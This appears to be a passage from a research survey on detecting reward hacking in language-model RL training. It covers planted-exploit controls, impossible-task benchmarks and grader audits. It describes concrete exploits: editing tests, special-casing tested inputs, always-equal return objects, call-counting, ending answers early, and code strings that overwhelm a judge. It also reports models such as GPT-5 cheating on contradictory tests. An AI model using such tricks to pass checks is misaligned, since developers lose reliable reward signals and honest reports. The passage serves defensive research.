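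Whether training finds an exploit depends more on how many unlikely choices the exploit requires than on its length. A policy that rewrites a test file may have to write dozens of words that rarely appear in honest solutions. But once it has begun to edit the file, each further word is likely given the words before it, so the whole exploit is nearly as likely as the choice to start editing. Similarly, a model that reasons before it answers may need only one unlikely step in its reasoning, such as mentioning that the test file is editable, to produce a long and elaborate exploit.

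This is why a small change to the policy can put an exploit within reach. In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to cheat only in its second run, after fine-tuning on data that included a few examples of cheating. If such examples multiply the chance of an exploit from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000, the number of responses needed to see it falls from hundreds of millions to a few thousand. (These probabilities are illustrative, since the experiment shows the result and not the exact change in probability.)

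The experiment considerably weakens the objection for exploits of this kind. A developer who relied on the first run would have been wrong about the next, although the two runs differed only in a small fraction of the fine-tuning data. Examples of cheating could get into such data by accident. But Llama3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero after the same treatment, so exposure to an exploit doesn't guarantee that training will amplify it.

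Greater ability can have a similar effect, though the studies that compared model sizes disagree about how often it does. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, only models large enough to predict what the flawed evaluator would accept went on to hack. Turner's second assumption rules out this situation, in which the policy has some grasp of what its grader rewards. The ability to predict the evaluator and the ability to hack it appeared together, which suggests but doesn't prove that one caused the other.

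Using a different optimizer, such as best-of-$n$ sampling from the finished policy, also changes the search. If the answers are equally good and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the highest-scoring of three answers has an average error of 0.85. The average rises to 3.2 for the highest-scoring of 1,000 and 4.9 for the highest-scoring of a million. A larger search finds larger errors, but only among answers the policy writes.

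### From gibberish to empty answers

The objection is strongest for the gibberish that specially built searches have found. A thousand times more training or a somewhat weaker KL penalty would make no practical difference to the chance of finding the string that Kwa and colleagues found by gradient search. The same is true of TOMPA's long mixtures of code and foreign words. A developer who trains an ordinary language model can reasonably ignore such exploits, unless the reward gives partial credit for each step toward them.

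Nobody has shown that real reward models have such a path from ordinary prose to high-scoring gibberish. With TOMPA's shuffled vocabulary, the untrained policy's outputs scored far below ordinary answers, which suggests that a policy moving away from normal language would usually lose reward at first.

The objection fails for short, natural exploits. The policy that exploited the Qwen process reward model had to make only one unusual choice, to end its answer early. If a policy did this once in 10,000 responses, a run of 59,000 responses would contain about six examples, each scoring far above a typical failed solution.

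The exploits Bukharin and colleagues found with their trained attacker are harder to classify. Repeating the prompt or leaving out punctuation takes no technical skill, and either is appropriate for some requests. Yet ordinary training mostly missed these faults, which supports the objection for those policies and prompts. This result gives much less assurance about a policy that already repeats its prompts when training starts.

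Loopholes that a model can work out from its surroundings are the least safe to dismiss. A visible test file, a scoring rule in the prompt or a description of the exploit in the training data can make a very unlikely response likely without changing the reward. Premise 4 is therefore more convincing for exploits that are simple to describe or close to normal behavior than for those that only an artificial search would find.

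## How to make a low hacking rate informative

A low hacking rate is better evidence if the developer can show that the same training run would have found an exploit if one existed. Researchers who attacked image classifiers checked their searches by looking for signs that a search had stalled and by testing it on models they knew were broken. Developers can do both with reward models, although some of the signs mean something different there.

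### The five warning signs for a reward model

Athalye and colleagues described five signs of masked gradients in attacks on classifiers. The reward-model versions below are adaptations that do not appear in their paper.

A single-step attack should never beat an iterative one. The closest equivalent for reward hacking is to compare the trained policy with best-of-$n$ sampling from the starting policy, which involves no learning. Suppose the best of 64 responses scores 2.1 on average, while the trained policy's responses average 1.6. Training has then raised the score less than simple selection could, so the low hacking rate comes from an unfinished search for high-scoring responses. The comparison works well if the developer switches off the KL penalty for it. Otherwise, the policy may score lower only because of the penalty.

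If a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, the gradient is misleading. This sign has no direct equivalent in policy-gradient training, which never uses the reward model's gradient, but a looser version compares searches that start with different amounts of information. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write faulty patches that would still pass a programming task's tests. It succeeded on 57.8% of tasks when it could see part of the correct fix and on 32.0% when it could not. The better-informed search did better, as expected. If it had done worse, the tester should have suspected a fault in it.

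An attack that may change an image without limit should always succeed, but removing the KL penalty does not guarantee reward hacking. The reward model may be sound, or the policy may never write the exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small policy without a KL penalty against a judge, a language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference. The judge accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems. Yet only five of the policy's 76,800 responses fit any of 14 known patterns of cheating, and the policy never learned to exploit the judge. Finding no hacking without the penalty is therefore still weak evidence that the reward model is sound. If hacking does appear, the developer learns that the policy could reach the exploit and that the penalty had been suppressing it.

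When random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses, the attack isn't working. A developer can run a similar check on a reward model by sampling many responses from the starting policy and reading the highest-scoring ones. If some are exploits that the trained policy never uses, training may have stopped too early. Exploits from other sources, such as a published list, show only that the reward model has errors. The policy may miss them because it never writes anything similar, as in the run by Lyu and colleagues.

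Finally, a larger limit should help an attack. In training, a larger limit means more steps, more samples or a weaker penalty. The developer can plot the reward model's score and the gold reward as the limit grows. A flat score suggests that the search is stuck. If the score rises and the gold reward doesn't, the policy is probably already exploiting the reward, even if people who read its responses notice few hacks.

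*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a gap of this kind during training. Its rewards came from rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks. It measured the share of newly credited criteria that a stronger reference panel would have rejected. With the more accurate of two checkers, this share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. Many rewards can therefore be undeserved even when the gap isn't growing.

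### Planting a known exploit

A positive control is a test on a case where the tester already knows the answer. For a training run, the developer plants an exploit and checks whether the policy finds it. If the policy misses it, the absence of other hacks is very little evidence about exploits as rare as the planted one.

The developer can plant the exploit in the reward, for example by adding points for a chosen phrase, or in the policy, by fine-tuning it on a few examples. Lyu and colleagues did both. They built a judge that accepted any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result, and the policy began exploiting it at step 150, after about 300 rewarded responses.

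In their main experiments, the researchers used real judges and changed the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers to mathematics problems, but replaced some of these with examples of the 14 patterns of cheating. One pattern was the words "Thought process:" with no solution after them. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They then trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps of 256 responses, while a hidden checker recorded which answers were really correct. They counted a pattern as exploited if wrong but accepted answers of that kind rose by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

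| Share of fine-tuning examples | Cases in which the policy exploited the pattern |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 42 |
| 0.3% | 0 of 112 |
| 1.2% | 2 of 112 |
| 4.0% | 7 of 112 |

A developer who planted an exploit at 0.3% would have learned that these runs could not find anything so rare. (The rise with the dose narrowly missed statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.056.)

Lyu and colleagues also worked out how common an exploit has to be. They define its exposure as

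$$E = N\,p\,a$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that use the exploit, and $a$ is the share of these that the judge accepts. Exposure is thus the expected number of rewarded exploits per step before training has changed the policy. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. To reach that level, an exploit that the judge accepts 63% of the time would have to make up about 1.2% of the policy's responses. Before the fine-tuning, all 14 patterns together made up about 0.01%.

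The number of steps before exploitation began was roughly proportional to $1/E$, where $E$ is the exposure. If exploitation begins at step 100 for a planted exploit with an exposure of 4, it should begin at about step 200 for one with an exposure of 2, and at about step 1,000 for one with an exposure of 0.4. A run of 300 steps without exploitation would then be fairly good evidence against an exploit with an exposure of 2, but almost none against one with an exposure of 0.4. These estimates are rough, since exploitation began at 62% to 73% of the predicted step when the researchers planted two patterns instead of 14.

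A control must also use the same kind of problems as the run it is meant to support. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of 21 runs on problems it could rarely solve and in none of 12 runs on easier ones. GRPO gives an accepted response more weight when the judge accepts few others in its group, which probably explains much of this difference. The more vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of early responses to hard problems, so each accepted response had a weight of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, and the weight was 0.7. A control that succeeds on hard problems is therefore no evidence that a run on easy ones would have found the exploit.

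The planted exploit should have a separate run, because once one exploit dominates the policy's responses, others hardly appear, and a successful control could hide the faults the developer is looking for. A few repeats also leave much doubt about how reliably training finds the planted exploit. If it takes hold in three runs out of three, the true chance of finding it could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

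The developer must also be able to detect when the policy uses the planted exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants exploits in command-line tasks and includes an automatic check for each one, so nobody has to read transcripts to find out whether the policy used it.

Instructions can make an exploit more common without any fine-tuning. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a range of prompts. One asks the model to hack whenever it can, because this helps test the training environment, and another describes hacking as something only dangerously misaligned systems do. Before training, a developer could sample from the policy with the encouraging prompt and see which exploits appear.

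### Tasks that only a hack can pass

In most evaluations of reward hacking, someone has to separate exploits from honest successes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making honest success impossible. It takes short, self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench and repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench, and uses a language model to alter their tests so that they contradict the written task.

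In one version, a single expected value is wrong, so a function that should return 2 for some input passes only if it returns 3. The other version keeps the correct test and adds a contradictory one, so the function has to return both 2 and 3 for the same input. The researchers instructed models to follow the written task, so any pass is a hack. For SWE-bench, they discarded altered tests that the original correct patch or an empty patch could still pass.

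GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong value. Models edited the tests, wrote special cases for the tested inputs, or returned objects that counted as equal to anything. Some programs counted how often the test had called them and changed their answer based on the count.

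Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on how often models cheated. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and report any flawed test. For o3, the rate fell from above 85% to 33%. The prompts made no significant difference to performance on the original tasks. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's cheating rate was 66% under a looser prompt and 54% under the strict one.

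Letting models stop and flag a task for human attention helped more there. With that option, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also hurt honest performance.

Zhong and colleagues tested finished models, so their rates don't show which exploits a training run would find. A developer could still use their design during training. Each evaluation would include some impossible tasks, where any reward is a sign of hacking, and the developer would vary the prompt to see whether a low rate depends on its wording.

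Impossible tasks also show what a model does when it cannot solve the problem, a case that easy benchmarks leave out. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more hacking on ambiguous programming problems than on clear ones, though only nine were ambiguous. Models that solved more problems generally hacked less, but the paper could not rule out that they would hack on harder tasks instead.

### Searching the grader before training

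Developers can also have a language model look for exploits before any policy trains on the reward. Rajan did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where a set of tests is the grader. Claude Sonnet 4 found an exploit in 22.4% of the tasks. With the same prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one in 57.8% on average over three runs, and in 35 of the 49 tasks (71%) when the runs are combined. Rajan therefore recommends repeating the search and reporting any such rate with the name of the model that searched.

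These rates depend on Rajan's broad definition of an exploit, which is any patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference fix on some input. For Sonnet 5.5, the task description mentioned that input in only 21.8% of tasks. The comparison with the reference was still necessary, because when the attacker could not see the reference fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were that fix.

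Other projects add a repair step. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) sets one agent to attack a grader and another to fix it. According to Rajan, this approach found 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks hackable. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tests the repaired graders against stronger agents that had no part in the repair, which is a better test than repeating the attack the repair was designed to stop. Rajan reports that Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 69.9% to 12.1% after weak-to-strong hardening. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) instead applies fuzzing, a standard method for finding software faults, to the grader's code.

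Repairs can make tests reject correct solutions. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to block exploits also rejected the correct fix. Blocking one exploit may just lead the policy to another. In two of their runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule against the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

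A search of the grader measures what the grader accepts, which is $a$ in the formula for exposure, but not how often a policy would write the exploit. The search may also miss what training finds, so it cannot replace a training run. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, a policy learned to put increasingly complex strings of code into its tool calls. These overwhelmed the language model acting as judge, which then accepted wrong results. Adding a check on style fixed this.

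### Testing a hardened reward model

A developer who has strengthened a reward model needs to know which searches it now resists. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* compared several kinds of adversarial training under the same attacks. These are the success rates on its 3-billion-parameter reward models:

| Adversarial training on | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model word swaps | Inserted sentence |
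|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Several attacks combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

An attack in the last column succeeds if an unrelated sentence raises the score of a good response, whereas the other attacks must raise the score of a rejected response above that of the preferred one.

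Training on one attack usually helped most against that attack. A reward model trained on inserted sentences would have looked almost perfect if tested only on those, but simple edits still fooled it 85% of the time. Even after the strongest training in the study, the word swaps succeeded 89.7% of the time. Larger models were not reliably harder to fool either. Among three public reward models from one family, simple edits succeeded 86% of the time against the version with 1 billion parameters, 57% with 3 billion and 84% with 8 billion.

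The paper also measured how much a small attack budget can mislead, using a document retriever instead of a reward model:

| Search | Ordinary retriever | Retriever trained on simple edits |
|---|---|---|
| 64 candidates per step, up to 128 steps | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| 256 candidates per step, up to 512 steps | 99.66% | 78.01% |

Adversarial training seemed to stop most attacks with the smaller budget, but more than three quarters succeeded when they could try up to 16 times as many candidates in total. Because a model can become harder to fool without becoming safe, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports the number of steps an attack needs as well as its success rate.

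The benefit for policies was modest. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter policies using either an ordinary reward model or one hardened by strong combined training. A language-model judge preferred the policy from the hardened reward model in 46.5% of comparisons and the other in 42.5%, with the rest tied. Under a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%. The hardened reward models also kept policies closer to the starting model. This fits with less reward hacking, but the comparison measured general preference, not a hacking rate.

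### What fixed test sets can show

A fixed test set is the weakest of these searches because it never adapts to the reward model. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 fixed changes, such as paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks, to an existing benchmark. Changing only the format of the final answers to mathematics problems could reduce a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Wu and colleagues expected attacks trained against a particular reward model to do more damage.

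Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On the benchmark's harder chat questions, the fixed changes now lowered its accuracy by 8.7 percentage points instead of 16.6. Accuracy on the altered questions rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, but part of the smaller drop came from accuracy on the unaltered questions falling from 70.6% to 66.4%. In the table of attacks above, training on paraphrases gave almost no protection against attacks that search. The two studies used different models and training methods, but they show why a gain on fixed changes need not carry over to an attack that keeps searching.

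*HARVE* tests eight reward models on RewardHackBench, its set of matched good and hacked responses. On average, the models ranked the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. Some failures were much larger than these averages suggest. When the hacked version left out necessary caveats, one 3-billion-parameter model ranked the good response higher only 21% of the time.

The paper also proposes a repair that needs no retraining. This type of reward model computes its score as $w\cdot h$, where $h$ is its internal representation of the response and $w$ is a fixed list of weights. The repair compares the representations of good and hacked responses to find directions associated with hacking, then reduces the part of $w$ that points along them. It raised accuracy on the targeted patterns by 21.1 percentage points on average. Accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 2.4 points, so the gain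 extended beyond the targeted patterns, but that benchmark is also a fixed set of examples.

Fixed sets take few resources to run, so developers can rerun them after every change and compare reward models on the same pairs. A single failure also proves that there is an error. Fixed sets are most useful for policy training if they contain specific exploits. Lyu and colleagues paired patterns that a policy had exploited with patterns that it had not, and checked how often each measure ranked the exploited pattern higher. The judge's acceptance rate for the pattern ranked it higher 93.7% of the time, and exposure 97.4%. The judge's overall accuracy ranked it higher only 37.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

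### Several reward models at once

An older remedy is to combine several reward models in an ensemble, in the hope that an exploit will not work on all of them. In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles help against overoptimization, and Eisenstein and colleagues reported that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), later work tried to make ensembles more efficient and their members more varied.

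Variety among the reward models in an ensemble matters because averaging their scores doesn't cancel errors they share. With four models, an exploit that gains 4 points from one and nothing from the others still raises the average by 1 point. Using the lowest score instead removes that gain, but it doesn't help against an exploit that all four models overrate by 1 point.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgments of four language models, three of them from families other than the policy's own. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, but the policy still learned to hack it, apparently with strategies that worked on several evaluators. The exploits that Bukharin and colleagues found hardly transferred between reward models, but they had trained each attacker against only one model, so it got no reward for fooling others. Training against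 an ensemble does reward exploits that fool several models. A developer therefore has to attack the ensemble itself, because testing it only with exploits found against its individual members would make it look more robust than it is.

### What to report with a low hacking rate

A reader can judge a low hacking rate only if the developer describes the search behind it. An adequate report might contain the following, with invented figures:

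| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Optimizer and starting policy | GRPO, from an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters |
| Prompts | 5,000 mathematics problems, of which the starting policy solves 20% |
| Samples | 800 steps of 256 responses, in five separate runs |
| Penalty | $\beta=0.05$, with five further runs at zero |
| Hacking rate | 2 exploits among 1,000 final responses that people read |
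| Positive control | An exploit planted in 1% of responses took hold in nine of ten runs, and one planted in 0.1% in none |
| Budget at which results stopped changing | The hacking rate and the gap to the gold reward were the same at 200, 400 and 800 steps |

These figures would be good evidence against an exploit that the policy writes 1% of the time at the start of training and that earns as much reward as the planted one, but almost no evidence about exploits ten times rarer. Without the control, a reader could not tell which of these exploits the figures were evidence against.

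A hacking rate that has stayed low can still rise with more training. In *Stop Summation*, one run showed no hacking until step 270. A planted exploit also helps here, because the step at which the model starts using it regularly gives a rough idea of how long a rarer exploit would need.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that offers another way to predict hacking beyond the end of a run. It tracks how likely a policy is to solve, hack or fail each training problem, and they fitted it to ten training runs of a 600-million-parameter model. For a 4-billion-parameter model, its predictions of when hacking would typically become dominant were off by 11.3%, about half the error of an estimate from five real runs. But the simulator only tracks hacks that a detector already recognizes, so it cannot predict an unknown exploit.

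A positive control applies only to the setup in which the developer ran it, so the developer has to repeat it after changing the policy, the prompts, the optimizer or the reward model.
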